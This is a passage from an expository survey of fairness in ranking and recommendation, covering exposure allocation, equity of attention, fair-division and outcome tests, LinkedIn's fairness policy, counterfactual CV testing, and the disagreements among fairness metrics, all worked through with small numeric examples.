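Between these extremes, the choice between the rules depends on the data. Singh and Joachims also tried them on 25 news articles, 15 from one source and 10 from another. Sorting put the first article from the smaller source around fifth place. Equal exposure moved that source to first or second place. Proportional exposure changed almost nothing, because the sorted list was already close to proportional.

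### Inside the groups

With the fair coin, exposure drops almost as steeply within each group as before, because the programme keeps viewer utility high by putting each group's best people first. The man with 0.80 gets an exposure of 0.82, and the man with 0.79 gets 0.47.

The women's gain is just as uneven. Moving from the sorted list to the fair coin raises the top woman's exposure from 0.43 to 0.82, about four-fifths of the women's total gain, while the third woman's rises only from 0.36 to 0.37. The fair coin also creates a new gap between the groups. The man with 0.78 now gets less than half the exposure of the woman with 0.77. The sorted list exaggerated his one-point lead, but he could fairly complain that the fair coin turns it into a large disadvantage.

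If each person is treated as a group of one, proportional exposure would give each of these six people an exposure between 0.53 and 0.57, and would reduce the employer's utility by 0.73% compared with the sorted list. A completely random order would reduce it by 0.78%. When candidates are this close, the viewer loses very little, so the argument for protecting groups but not individuals has to rest on something other than lost utility.

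### Settling accounts over many rankings

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, start with individuals. Position bias affects everybody in a list, they argue, whatever group they belong to. Their rule is that attention should be proportional to relevance for each person, and they apply it to a series of rankings, because no single one is likely to satisfy it. For any two candidates *a* and *b*,

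(*a*'s total attention) / (*a*'s total relevance) = (*b*'s total attention) / (*b*'s total relevance),

where the totals run over all the rankings so far. If every individual gets a proportional share, every group does too. When the platform suspects that the scores are biased and can't correct them, Biega and colleagues suggest equal attention instead. They would also use it where relevance has no role, as in a list of election candidates on an information site.

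A platform can follow the rule by keeping a running total of each candidate's attention and relevance. Biega and colleagues rescale attention and relevance so that each adds up to 1, and measure unfairness as the sum of the absolute gaps between them. On the sorted list of six, the man in first place gets 30% of the attention for 17% of the relevance, and the woman in last place gets 11% for 16%. If the next list starts with the candidates whose attention falls furthest short of their relevance, it reverses the first list, with relevance scores running from 0.75 at the top to 0.80 at the bottom.

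That second list would give the employer who sees it 1.6% less utility than sorting. To protect such viewers, Biega and colleagues set a minimum quality for every list, such as 80% of the sorted list's. An integer programme (a linear programme in which each unknown must be 0 or 1) then finds the order that narrows the gaps most while meeting that minimum. The order changes from search to search because the accounts change, not because of a lottery.

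They tested the method on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as the measure of relevance. Sorting by rating made unfairness grow steadily with every search, because the same listings came first each time. With no minimum set for ranking quality, the method kept unfairness from growing. When viewers saw only the top listing, unfairness fell almost to zero each time every listing had had a turn at the top. Airbnb ratings are close together, with many ties at the top, so the method could redistribute much of the attention without lowering quality. In artificial data where relevance fell exponentially and only first place counted, even a minimum quality of 50% left the list sorted by relevance.

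These tests estimated attention from assumed curves, not from guests' behaviour, so they show that the accounting works but not that hosts would earn more. Repeatedly solving for a new order also takes a lot of computation. Biega and colleagues had to limit each reordering to 100 candidates, which sometimes made unfairness start growing again. *Fast online ranking with fairness of exposure* describes a system that reaches the same kind of balance with less computation. It keeps running totals, adjusts each candidate's score as the totals change, and sorts. Each viewer gets one fixed list, which takes about as much computation as ordinary sorting.

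### Equal attention for equal relevance

If attention is added up across different searches, a software engineer who is owed attention could receive it in searches for network technicians, where few employers want her. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures exposure separately for each information need, meaning what one search is meant to find. Within that search, equally relevant candidates should have the same expected exposure.

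Their rule differs from proportional exposure in how it treats candidates with different grades. The ideal system puts every candidate of a higher grade above every candidate of a lower one and shuffles only within grades, so a viewer who cares only about grades loses nothing. Any fixed list breaks the rule if two candidates share a grade, because one of them always comes first.

The result then depends on how wide the grades are. If each percentage point is a separate grade, the sorted list of six applicants is already perfectly fair. If the grades are two points wide, the man with 0.78 and the woman with 0.77 share a grade and take turns in third and fourth place, with an exposure of 0.47 each. If "suitable for the job" is a single grade, all six get 0.55 and the order is random. Diaz and colleagues use grades that human assessors have given to documents, which is reasonable for web pages.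 For job applicants, somebody has to decide which differences are too small to matter, and that decision largely determines how exposure is divided, though the fairness rule appears to determine it.

Diaz and colleagues score a system by the squared distance between the exposure each item gets and the exposure it would get from the ideal system. Two parts of this distance matter, one measuring how unequally the system spreads exposure and the other how much exposure goes to relevant items. Changing the amount of randomness in the ranking trades one against the other. They compared two ways of shuffling a sorted list. One swaps random pairs, and the other, Plackett–Luce sampling, fills each place in turn by a random draw that favors items with higher scores. Plackett–Luce sampling did better at every level of inequality, both on 440 sets of search results from an earlier research competition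 and on film recommendations.

They also trained a ranking model to aim for the ideal exposure directly. On 10,000 web queries, this improved their summary score by 3.9%, from 0.229 to 0.238, over training on relevance and shuffling afterwards. The gain is statistically significant but modest, so ordinary relevance scores with sensible shuffling perform nearly as well.

Their framework also works without fixed position weights, such as when viewers tend to stop once they have found something relevant. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021) describes a shared research competition that adopted this kind of model. Each system had to produce several rankings per query, and the competition compared authors' expected exposure with a target. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) extends the comparison to recommendations, for all users and all items at once.

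### Attention from the wrong viewers

Exposure helps a candidate only if the viewers might choose her. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, note that a site could show men to employers with high-paying jobs and women to employers with low-paying ones, and still pass every test of equal or proportional exposure. They also ask why exposure should be proportional to relevance rather than, say, to its square, and nobody has given a good reason for either choice.

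Their small example has two viewers and two candidates. In hiring terms, suppose a bank and a hospital each see only the top name on their list. Ana's relevance is 0.8 to the bank and 0.5 to the hospital. Ben's is 0.3 to the bank and 0.4 to the hospital. Ana's total relevance is 1.3 and Ben's is 0.7, and there are two first places to share, so proportional exposure gives Ana 1.3 of them and Ben 0.7. The most useful way to do this is to put Ana first for the bank every time and for the hospital 30% of the time, with Ben first for the hospital the other 70%.

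Saito and Joachims measure a candidate's impact as the expected number of suitable viewers who see that candidate. Ben's is 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28. If the site had tossed a fair coin for each employer, his impact would have been 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.35, so a rule meant to protect him leaves him worse off than chance. He would also prefer Ana's places to his own, because they would give him an impact of 1.0 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.42.

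Saito and Joachims construct similar examples for markets of any size. As the market grows, the least popular candidate's impact under proportional exposure becomes a smaller fraction of what a random order would give. With 100 viewers and 100 candidates, the fraction is at most 4%.

Their remedy comes from the theory of fair division, which studies how to share goods among people who value them differently. Applied to rankings, two of its principles require that no candidate prefer another candidate's places to their own, and that no candidate do worse than under a random order. To satisfy both, the site picks the lottery that maximises the product of all the candidates' impacts, which economists call Nash social welfare. Sorting by relevance instead maximises the sum of the impacts, which can be large even if some candidates get nothing and the product is therefore zero.

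In the example, the product is largest when the bank always sees Ana and the hospital always sees Ben. Ana's impact is then 0.8 and Ben's is 0.4. Neither would prefer the other's exposure, and both do better than under the random order. Viewers' total utility is 1.20, slightly less than the 1.23 under proportional exposure and the 1.30 if both employers always see Ana. When only the first place counts, Saito and Joachims prove that the method always meets both requirements. When lower places count too, the guarantee is approximate and requires each candidate to have several nearly identical competitors, which is more plausible in a large market.

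In a simulated market with 100 viewers and 50 candidates, where a few candidates were much more popular than the rest, proportional exposure left about 40% of candidates more than 10% worse off than a random order would have. Sorting left about 80% that much worse off, and the Nash method almost none, but the Nash method reduced the rankings' usefulness to viewers more than proportional exposure did. A modified version that gives popular candidates more weight cut envy in the simulation by over 40%, and its reduction in usefulness to viewers was at most about 4% greater than under proportional exposure. On a real dataset of labelled documents, the same version produced more envy than proportional exposure, so the weighting needs tuning.

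The remedy sends each candidate to the viewers who want them most, so it works only when viewers want different things. If all employers rate the applicants identically, relevance has no effect on the result, and the product is largest when every applicant gets the same exposure. In the single search with the hard pool, the Nash method would put all six applicants in a random order, including the woman with a relevance of 0.01, which would make the ranking about 22% worse for the employer. No applicant would envy another or do worse than chance, but the employer would be unlikely to consider it a good search. Fair division is very useful for matching candidates with viewers but gives little guidance on how much more exposure a more relevant candidate should get.

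### What a lottery offers the person who comes last

The fair coin equalises the two groups' average exposure, but it makes almost no difference to the woman with a relevance of 0.75. She is sixth if it favours the men and fifth if it favours the women.

The coin does matter to the woman with 0.77, who is either first or second. If 200 employers search for the same skills, about 100 of them see her first, and the attention she gets is close to her expected exposure of 0.82. If a single employer is filling a single job, there is one draw, and 0.82 is an average over possible lists, of which the employer sees only one. If the site ties the draw to the employer's identity, repeating the search won't change the result. Even over ten searches with separate draws, a fair coin puts her first no more than twice about 5% of the time.

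A lottery also ignores past results, so somebody who was unlucky yesterday has the same odds today as somebody who was lucky. Equity of attention ranks people higher after they have missed out, but this only helps if they are ranked again. In a test on the question-and-answer network StackExchange, Biega and colleagues found that attention took longer to even out for people who appeared in few rankings. Waiting may be acceptable for an Airbnb host who appears in searches every day, but a job applicant may be in the pool for only a few weeks, and a higher rank later would not give her another chance at the vacancy she missed.

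The coin toss matters more if the employer sees only the first three names, because it then decides whether the man with 0.79 or the woman with 0.76 appears at all. The man with 0.78 never appears, although he is more relevant than the woman with 0.76, who appears half the time.

The case for a lottery is strongest when the candidates have nearly equal claims to something that they can't share. If their scores differ by one point in a hundred, a draw seems a better way to decide who comes last than a difference that could reflect the preferences of a few biased employers. The loser at least knows that she had a real chance. The case weakens as the scores move apart, and it fails in the hard pool, where a random draw overrides a difference that nearly every employer would recognise. It also leaves out the viewers, who may dislike a partly random list. Diaz and colleagues note that research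 has yet to settle how randomisation affects users' satisfaction.

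## What counts as merit, and how far the measures can be trusted

Dividing attention in proportion to relevance assumes that the platform knows each candidate's relevance and that relevance entitles her to attention. The first assumption fails when a model misjudges how many employers would want an applicant. The second can fail even when the model's estimate is accurate, because some employers may reject her for being a woman, and a proportional rule will then give her less attention for the same reason.

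### Two assumptions about the scores

In their survey, Zehlike and colleagues use a framework that separates a person's actual qualities from the measurements of them. A university may care about an applicant's intelligence and grit, but it sees test scores and school grades. Because nobody can observe the underlying qualities, nobody can check how well the measurements capture them. Whoever designs the ranking has to make an assumption about this, and the survey describes two extremes.

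People who hold the "what you see is what you get" view assume that scores reflect real differences closely enough to use. Those who hold the "we are all equal" view assume that groups don't differ in the qualities that matter, so any gap between their scores comes from distorted measurement. In 2015, for example, white students averaged 534 on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance test, and black students averaged 428. Under the first view, the white students were better prepared for a maths degree, while under the second, unequal schooling and a biased test account for the whole gap.

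The face-value view supports equal treatment, where the platform ignores group membership and either sorts by score or divides attention in proportion to score. The equal-groups view supports equal outcomes, such as minimum representation that matches each group's share of the pool, or equal average exposure for men and women.

For the six software engineers, the two views lead to nearly the same division of attention, because the men's average score (0.79) is so close to the women's (0.76). But they disagree about which ranking is worse for the employer. If the scores are taken at face value, the fair coin that equalises exposure lowers the list's utility to the employer by 0.43%. If instead the groups are equal and the model scores every woman 0.03 too low, the best list alternates between men and women, and it makes no difference who comes first in each pair. The coin then loses no utility,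 while sorting by the distorted scores loses about 0.12%. The utility lost to a fairness rule therefore depends on an assumption that can't be checked from the scores.

Many real cases fall between the extremes. In the survey's example, students who can afford a lot of test preparation get scores that overstate their potential, while other students' scores understate theirs. A better test would help because the measurement is wrong. With the pilots ranked by flight hours, however, if airlines gave black pilots fewer chances to fly, the records of their hours are accurate, and they may really have less experience. Anyone who wants to compensate them has to argue that people shouldn't lose out because of a disadvantage they didn't choose. One approach in the survey ranks people separately within each group and takes the best from each list.

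### Testing whether equal scores lead to equal outcomes

Yu and Saint-Jacques try to avoid assumptions about unobserved ability. They borrow the outcome test from the economist Gary Becker. If an employer holds women to a higher standard than men, the weakest woman he hires should do better at the job than the weakest man. An auditor can detect the higher standard without knowing what the employer looked for.

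A test for bias has to compare the people from each group who only just got in. In one example, an employer hires everyone whose chance of doing well is at least 0.6. The standard is the same for both groups, but 75% of one group's hires succeed and 78% of the other's, because the two groups' qualifications above the cut-off differ. In another, an algorithm scores one group 0.2 too low, so its members need a true chance of 0.8 to reach a cut-off of 0.6. The people selected from each group succeed 90% of the time, so comparing the averages would miss the bias.

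For a filter, the people who only just got in are those slightly above the threshold. In a ranked list, any small change in score can move a candidate to a different place, so the test applies at every score. Writing *Y* for the outcome the system tries to predict and *s* for the score, it requires that

average *Y* of men with score *s* = average *Y* of women with score *s*, for every *s*.

If women with a score of 0.6 do better than men with a score of 0.6, the system has underrated the women and may have placed them too low.

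Yu and Saint-Jacques applied this to older versions of two LinkedIn systems. InstaJob, which notifies people about new jobs, predicts an outcome with three possible values: 0 if the person doesn't apply, 1 if they apply and a recruiter pays attention to the application, and an undisclosed value in between if they apply and get no attention. Yu and Saint-Jacques divided the notified people into ten bands by score and looked at the band just above the threshold. Men in that band had better outcomes than women with similar scores, so the system was underrating the men.

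They then simulated what would happen if LinkedIn corrected the scores and sent the same number of notifications for each job. Men and people of unknown gender would get more notifications, and women would get fewer. The total outcome would rise by almost 1%. LinkedIn withheld the size of the shift between genders. They had to guess how people below the threshold would have responded from the results for the band just above it, so only a live trial could confirm the gain.

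The other system, People You May Know, ranks suggested connections. Women did better than men with similar scores, so the system was underrating women. The paper's description of the correction is confusing because it moves men up the list, while correcting this bias should move women up. The finding that equal scores led to unequal outcomes is more reliable than the account of the new ranking.

### When the outcomes are biased too

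The outcome test can't detect bias in the outcomes themselves. Suppose a man and a woman would each suit 80% of employers, but one employer in ten ignores every application from a woman. Her success rate is then 72%. A model that scores them 0.80 and 0.72 passes the test, while one that scores both 0.80 fails because women with that score do worse than men with it. Correcting the second model would lower her rank.

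The same doubt applies to InstaJob. Yu and Saint-Jacques cite evidence that women are more hesitant to apply for jobs than similarly qualified men. If that explains part of the gap, the correction would take notifications away from women who could do the job just as well. The data can't show how much of the gap comes from applicants' hesitation, recruiters' bias or real differences in fit.

Yu and Saint-Jacques accept this limit. They call such effects human bias and argue that changing the notifications won't fix it. They suggest telling an applicant that she is in the top 10% of the pool, or drawing recruiters' attention to experience and education and away from names and photos. Knowing whether a model adds bias of its own is useful, but a platform that sends women fewer notifications because recruiters ignore women also reduces the number of women who apply, and the next version of the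 model may learn from the result. Yu and Saint-Jacques leave such feedback outside the scope of their paper.

LinkedIn's policy makes this division. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* gives the example of a search that returns 80 men and 20 women for a job where 20% of the qualified people are women. The model should predict equally well for both groups. Raising the women's share above 20% would mean treating candidates differently by gender, so LinkedIn leaves that to the teams that design the product. They can, for instance, tell a recruiter that women are underrepresented in the search and suggest broader criteria.

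The policy also requires engineers fixing a biased model to look for the cause first, then try remedies that don't use gender, such as more balanced training data. They can use demographic data only as a last resort, and only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. LinkedIn's researchers acknowledge that equal treatment might preserve existing inequality and could even harm underrepresented groups, but they call it a "conscious choice". They argue that engineers don't know enough about each product's social setting to make such trade-offs. Assigning that responsibility to product teams is reasonable, but it protects people only if those teams act, and the paper leaves the details of their strategy to future work.

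### Treating merit as uncertain

Both the proportional rules and the outcome test treat a score as a single number. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, point out that a platform never observes merit directly. It has only evidence such as grades or star ratings, so each person's merit could take a range of values, some more likely than others. Sorting by the best guess ignores this uncertainty, because a candidate who is 51% likely to be the better of two always comes first.

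Under their rule, a candidate who has probability *ρ* of being among the *k* most deserving must be placed in the first *k* with probability at least *φρ*, where the platform chooses *φ* between 0 and 1. Suppose there is one place, and a 60% chance that the man with 0.78 is a better match than the woman with 0.77. With *φ* = 1, he gets the place 60% of the time and she gets it 40%. With *φ* = 0.5, she must get it at least 20% of the time. With *φ* = 0, the platform can simply sort by estimated merit. A platform can satisfy the strictest version, *φ* = 1, by drawing a plausible merit for each candidate at random and sorting by the draws.

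Uncertainty about merit is a better reason for a lottery than a wish to spread attention. With good evidence, a platform would almost never draw a woman first in the hard pool. The rule also doesn't require anyone to decide which score differences are too small to matter, since the uncertainty determines that. But the range of possible merits comes from the same data as the scores. If employers have rejected women for years, a model can estimate a woman's chances as low with very little uncertainty, and the rule will treat that estimate as reliable.

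### Changing the identity on a CV

Another way to test a screening system is to change an applicant's identity, keep the qualifications the same and see whether the result changes. Researchers have long done this with human employers by sending out matched applications that differ only in a detail such as the name. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, use language models to produce the matched CVs. Six of the seven authors work for ManpowerGroup, a staffing company.

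The method first has a language model write CVs with no name, age or other identity details. Some fit the job and some don't, so the test can catch both qualified people who drop out and unqualified people who get in because of identity details. The model then writes versions of each CV that change only those details. The example covers five jobs with 100 base candidates and nine altered versions, which combine gender, North African or French names, age, distance from work, languages and disability. The neutral reference is a young French man who lives nearby and has no disability.

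A language model then reduces each CV to fields such as role, skills and education. A separate model turns the fields and the job description into lists of numbers and scores each applicant by how closely the applicant's numbers match the job's. The score therefore measures text similarity and is not a rating by the language model.

The researchers ran nine checks on each of the ten versions and classed 86 of the 90 results as passes and four as borderline. Average scores rose slightly in every altered version, by 0.001 to 0.007. Changing the identity details changed who held four to eight of the 50 top-ten places across the five jobs. The lowest ratio under the four-fifths rule was 0.84. The version describing an older, disabled woman who lived nearby and spoke only French had the largest changes in score and rank. Its average rank change, 5.3 places out of 100, was borderline. The other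 three borderline results concerned the quality of the ranking, and one of them was for the neutral CVs.

These results are weak evidence that such systems are fair, for several reasons:

- The researchers ranked each version only against CVs of the same version. If the system took the same number of points off every disabled applicant, nobody's rank would change, so only the average score could reveal it.
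- The step that reduces each CV to role, skills and education probably removes most identity details before scoring.
- Rewriting a CV in any way can move it a few places. The study has no comparison with CVs that the model rewrote without changing the identity, so some of the movement may be noise.
- Seven of the 86 passes compare the neutral CVs with themselves.

Yashwant and colleagues describe the example as an illustration, based on a single run with invented CVs and an invented rule for who counts as a match. They also cite two 2024 studies in which signals of race and gender did affect how language models treated applicants. A more useful test would pool all the versions, as in a real vacancy, and include a language model that scores the applicants itself. The researchers recommend a different model family for this scoring, because a model might favour CVs in its own style.

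### One pair of lists, four verdicts

Even when the scores and outcomes are correct, the choice of measure can determine whether a ranking is judged fair. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) sets out thirteen properties that a measure of group fairness might need and checks eleven measures against them, most of which have only a few. One example compares a list with a single woman at the top to a list with many women at the bottom.

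Suppose a recruiter could see either of two ranked lists of four people, both drawn from a large pool with equal numbers of men and women. The first runs woman, man, man, man, and the second runs man, man, woman, woman.

| Measure | Woman first, then three men | Two men, then two women |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of the four places | 25% | 50% |
| Women's exposure as a share of men's | 64% | 57% |
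| FA\*IR test with *p* = 0.5 | passes | passes |
| LinkedIn's floors with a 50% target | fails at the fourth place | fails at the second place |

In a list of four, counting the women in all four places favours two women in third and fourth place over one woman at the top. Exposure favours the woman at the top, because logarithmic weights make first place worth more than third and fourth together. In a list of six, exposure favours three women at the bottom, whose total exposure is 55% of the men's, over one woman at the top, whose exposure is 43% of the men's. Schumacher and colleagues would want this pattern, in which a high place matters more in short lists and the number of women matters more in long ones.

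The table also depends on dividing each group's exposure by the group's size in the pool. If an auditor instead averages over only the people on the list, the single woman at the top has an exposure of 1.00 and the three men average 0.52, which makes the men look badly treated.

### Scales, small groups and unreachable scores

Measures that divide exposure by relevance can also give a different result when someone adds a constant to every relevance score, even though the order stays the same. Schumacher and colleagues did this with Wikipedia articles in five searches, and in two of them a result that favoured the protected group became one that disadvantaged it. The same reversal happens in the hard pool. On the sorted list, the women get about 22 times the exposure that their average relevance of 0.02 would justify compared with the men. If the platform adds 1 to every score, the men's average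 relevance becomes 1.81 and the women's 1.02, and on the same list the women get about 2% less exposure than their relevance would justify. An auditor who uses a proportional measure needs to know what zero means on the scale.

Small groups cause a different problem. In a list of 100 people with ten women, the women's average exposure is 0.06 below the men's if all ten are at the bottom, and 0.27 above it if all ten are at the top. The worst possible result for women therefore looks like a mild gap. Schumacher and colleagues found this pattern in most of the measures they tested, and warn against relying on them when a small minority already faces discrimination.

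A measure's best score may also be out of reach. With the six engineers, the most even fixed order gives one group 90% of the other's exposure, so a platform that shows one fixed list can never score 100%. In a doctoral thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela (2025) examines a wide range of measures and finds that some can't reach their theoretical best or worst scores and others fail because they divide by zero. Rampisela corrects some of these flaws and classes others as impossible to resolve.

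### Missing labels and assumed attention

*Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020) applied several fairness measures to the same real systems: academic search engines from three research competitions, with 14, 23 and 5 systems, and four algorithms that recommended books to 5,000 users. The measures often disagreed about which system was fairest, and pairs that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another. The study doesn't establish which design choices caused the disagreements, so a platform can't use it to choose the right measure. But its results clearly show that one measure is not enough to decide which system is fairest.

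Yang and Stoyanovich's prefix measures had to be dropped in one case because many authors had no group label. The measures give a perfect score to any list with fewer than ten people of known group, so a job site that knows the gender of only nine of its 30 applicants can get that score whatever order it puts them in. An auditor can leave out people without labels or treat them as a third group, but neither choice shows how the site treated the women among them. Inferring gender from first names, as LinkedIn's outside auditors mostly did, replaces the missing labels with guesses.

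Exposure also depends on the assumed attention curve. Raj and Ekstrand describe several, including one in which the viewer moves on to the next name with a fixed probability, called patience. On the sorted list of engineers, the logarithmic curve gives the women 45% less exposure than the men. With a patience of 0.9 the gap is 27%, and with a patience of 0.5 it is 88%. Changing the curve can also reverse a comparison between two lists. For the two four-name lists, women's exposure as a share of men's is as follows.

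| Assumed viewer | Woman first, then three men | Two men, then two women |
|---|---|---|
| Patience of 0.9 | 41% | 81% |
| Patience of 0.5 | 114% | 25% |

The list with two women looks fairer if viewers read far down the ranking, and the list with a woman at the top looks fairer if they stop early. A platform should therefore measure its own viewers' behaviour before it reports exposure.

Even a measured attention curve describes an average page. The models that Raj and Ekstrand list calculate attention from position, and in one case also from the relevance of the candidates higher up. None of them allows for a candidate who stands out, such as the only applicant on the page with a photo or a "sponsored" label. If such a profile attracts extra attention in fifth place, the curve underestimates its exposure and probably overestimates that of its neighbours.

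### Inequality between groups and inside them

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, argue that a single score also hides where the inequality lies. They use the generalised entropy index, which economists developed to study inequality. For *M* providers with exposures *e*₁ to *e*ₘ and a mean of *μ*, the index is

GE(*α*) = 1/(*M* *α*(*α* − 1)) × Σ*ⱼ* [(*eⱼ*/*μ*)^*α* − 1]

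A low value of *α* puts more weight on providers with very little exposure, and a high value puts more weight on those with a great deal. (At *α* = 0, the formula becomes the average of −ln(*eⱼ*/*μ*).)

Suppose four musicians share 400 units of attention. One music service divides them 220, 60, 60 and 60, and another divides them 130, 130, 130 and 10. With *α* = 2, the first service scores 0.24 and the second 0.14, so the second looks fairer. With *α* = 0, the scores are 0.19 and 0.38, and the order reverses. Li and colleagues often found such reversals when they compared recommendation methods on three real datasets. Choosing *α* means judging whether it is worse to neglect one musician or to favour another, so a platform that reports only one score has made that judgement without explaining it.

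The index is also the exact sum of inequality between groups and inequality within them. With *α* = 2, the index for the sorted list of six engineers is 0.080, of which 0.042 is between men and women and 0.038 is within the two groups. The fair coin lowers the total to 0.060 by removing the inequality between men and women, but it raises the inequality within the groups by about 60%, from 0.038 to 0.060, mostly because of the top woman's gain.

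The split works only if every provider belongs to exactly one known group, so missing labels are a problem here too. The index also does not account for relevance, so its ideal value occurs when everyone gets an equal share of attention, even in the hard pool.

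## Whether the results serve different viewers equally well

A ranking can divide attention fairly among candidates and still serve some viewers badly. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of a job site whose recommendations are worse for women than for other users. The simplest standard of fairness to viewers is equal quality of results, under which each group of viewers gets about the same viewer utility.

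### How an average hides a minority

A candidate's relevance is an average over viewers, and people who type the same search don't always want the same thing. Suppose 80% of the employers who search for "developer" want someone who builds websites (type A), 20% want someone who builds phone apps (type B), and neither group has any use for the other type. Type A candidates then have a relevance of 0.8 and type B candidates 0.2. If the search returns three candidates of each type, sorting by relevance puts all of type A first.

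With the logarithmic position weights, employers who want websites get a utility of 2.13 from this list, while those who want apps get 1.17, which is 45% less. The average over all employers is 1.94, the highest any order can give, so a site's operators will see no problem if they track only the average. If the page shows only three names, the employers who want apps get a utility of zero.

If the site knew what each employer wanted, it could show them different lists, and everyone would then get 2.13. But a one-word search doesn't show what the employer needs, so one list, or one lottery over lists, often has to serve both groups.

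### How much the minority should count

Wang and Joachims (2021), in *User Fairness, Item Fairness, and Diversity for Rankings in Two-Sided Markets*, score a ranking with a kind of formula that economists use for social welfare:

Fairness to viewers = Σ *ρ*(*G*) × *f*(*U*(*G*)), summed over the viewer groups *G*

Here *U*(*G*) is the group's average utility and *ρ*(*G*) is its share of all viewers. The function *f* is increasing and concave, which means it rises more slowly as utility grows, so an extra unit of utility adds more to the score when it goes to a group that has little. The platform picks the ranking with the highest score.

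In the developer example, the two groups' utilities always add up to 3.30, so the formula only determines how to divide that total. If *f* is the logarithm, the ideal division is proportional to group size, so a 60/40 split gives the majority 1.98 and the minority 1.32. The site can achieve this by showing the list with type A first 85% of the time and the reverse list 15% of the time. A fixed list that moves one type A candidate from third place to last gives nearly the same division.

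With an 80/20 split, the ideal division is 2.64 for the majority and 0.66 for the minority. No list can give the majority more than 2.13, so the sorted list does not change. The formula would favour the majority even more if the places allowed it. The same happens with any majority above about 64%. Other choices of curve and weights do change the list, as the table shows for the 80/20 split.

| Rule | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average over viewers |
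|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by average relevance | 2.13 | 1.17 | 1.94 |
| Logarithm, weighted by group size | 2.13 | 1.17 | 1.94 |
| −1/*u*², weighted by group size | 2.03 | 1.28 | 1.88 |
| Logarithm, each group counted once | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The moral choice is therefore which curve and weights to use. Weighting groups by size gives every employer equal influence. Counting each group once gives an employer in the minority four times the influence of one in the majority, which seems right to people who think nobody should get worse results just because their group is small. But a tiny group then has as much influence on the list as a huge one, and whoever draws the group boundaries can change the result by splitting a group in two.

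The logarithm protects the minority from getting nothing, because a utility of zero would make the score minus infinity. If the page shows only three names, even at 80/20 the best division gives the minority 0.43 and the majority 1.70. Wang and Joachims prove that some curve always prevents a group from getting zero when another ranking could avoid it.

Researchers rarely defend choices like these. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, reviewed more than 160 publications and found that most didn't make clear which moral claim they addressed.

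### Equality, the worst-off viewer and envy

When one list has to serve both kinds of employer, making the minority better off means making the majority worse off. Equalizing utility and maximizing the minimum utility then give the same result, 1.65 for each group. The majority loses 0.48 per employer, and the minority gains the same amount.

Equality looks much worse when every viewer gets a personal list. Suppose a nurse lives in a city with many nursing vacancies, and the best list the site could show her has a utility of 3. The best list for a marine biologist in the same city has a utility of only 1, because few jobs there suit her. To make their utilities equal, the site would have to hide good jobs from the nurse until her list also had a utility of 1. The biologist would gain nothing, since she can't use nursing jobs. The highest-minimum rule gives the biologist her best list and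 does not limit the nurse's.

In *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (2021), Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues make this objection to equal utility and test it on music and film data, using a model to fill gaps in people's recorded tastes. Pushing utilities towards equality lowered total utility by 10% for music and 5% for films.

They propose envy-freeness instead, the rule that Saito and Joachims use for candidates, under which no viewer would prefer another viewer's recommendations to her own:

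*u*ₘ(*m*'s list) ≥ *u*ₘ(*n*'s list), for all viewers *m* and *n*

Both sides of the inequality use *m*'s own preferences. The nurse and the biologist pass, because neither wants the other's list. Giving everybody their best list creates no envy, since a site can show the same song or advert to any number of people. In the music data, equalising utility would have left 61% of listeners preferring somebody else's recommendations by more than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1.

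But a ranking can be envy-free and still serve some viewers badly. The sorted list of developers passes, even though one group gets 45% less from it, because everyone sees the same list and has no other list to envy. Do and colleagues found this in their simulation. A model too crude to tell listeners apart recommended the same popular items to everyone and produced no envy. Slightly better models produced envy, which faded as they captured people's tastes more fully. Envy-freeness is a good test of whether personalisation favours some viewers over others, but it doesn't reliably show whether a minority gets decent results.

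It is also hard to check, because a site doesn't know how a viewer would respond to a list she has never seen. The audit that Do and colleagues designed sometimes shows a viewer what the system would have recommended to someone else, and compares her responses with those to her own recommendations. It goes back to her own recommendations whenever the average quality of what she sees is about to fall below a set fraction of normal. With their settings, testing 41 viewers, each with recommendations from 75 others, is enough for a site of any size. If none of them is envious, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 90% of viewers would prefer no more than 10% of other viewers' recommendations to their own by a meaningful margin. An outsider can't run this audit without the platform's help, and Do and colleagues warn that showing people each other's recommendations could raise privacy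 problems.

### A varied list is not the same as a fair one

When it is unclear what a viewer wants, a common hedge is to mix the types of results. Researchers call this diversity, and it can be mistaken for fairness to viewers. Wang and Joachims distinguish the two by when they apply the curve. Their fairness formula averages a group's utility over everything its members might want and every list the lottery might draw, then applies the curve. Their diversity formula applies the curve to the utility for each need in each list, then averages.

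This changes the answer in both directions. Suppose only first place gets any attention, and 80% of employers need type A candidates while the other 20% want apps and need type B. Fairness with the logarithm puts a type B candidate first in 20% of searches. Diversity always puts type A first, because a single list can meet only one need and type A serves more employers, so the employers who want apps get nothing.

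Suppose all six places count again, the split is 60/40, and the groups compared are male and female recruiters, with 40% of each wanting apps. Every list gives men and women the same average utility, so the fairness formula produces the sorted list again. Recruiters of both sexes who want apps do badly with that list, whereas ranking for diversity would mix the types.

Wang and Joachims also compared diversity and fairness on 100 films, treating genres as needs. The ranking that maximised diversity scored 1.390 on fairness to men and women, below the 1.447 of ordinary sorting. The ranking that maximised fairness scored 1.476 and lost 1.3% of overall utility. Wang and Joachims made up the men's and women's tastes, so the results show that maximising diversity can reduce fairness, but not how real film viewers fare.

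### Can one person's satisfaction be compared with another's?

Equal quality assumes that a utility of 1.17 means the same for one viewer as for another. Do and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen on the difficulty of comparing utilities between people, and they see it as an advantage of envy-freeness that it only compares the same person's utility from two lists.

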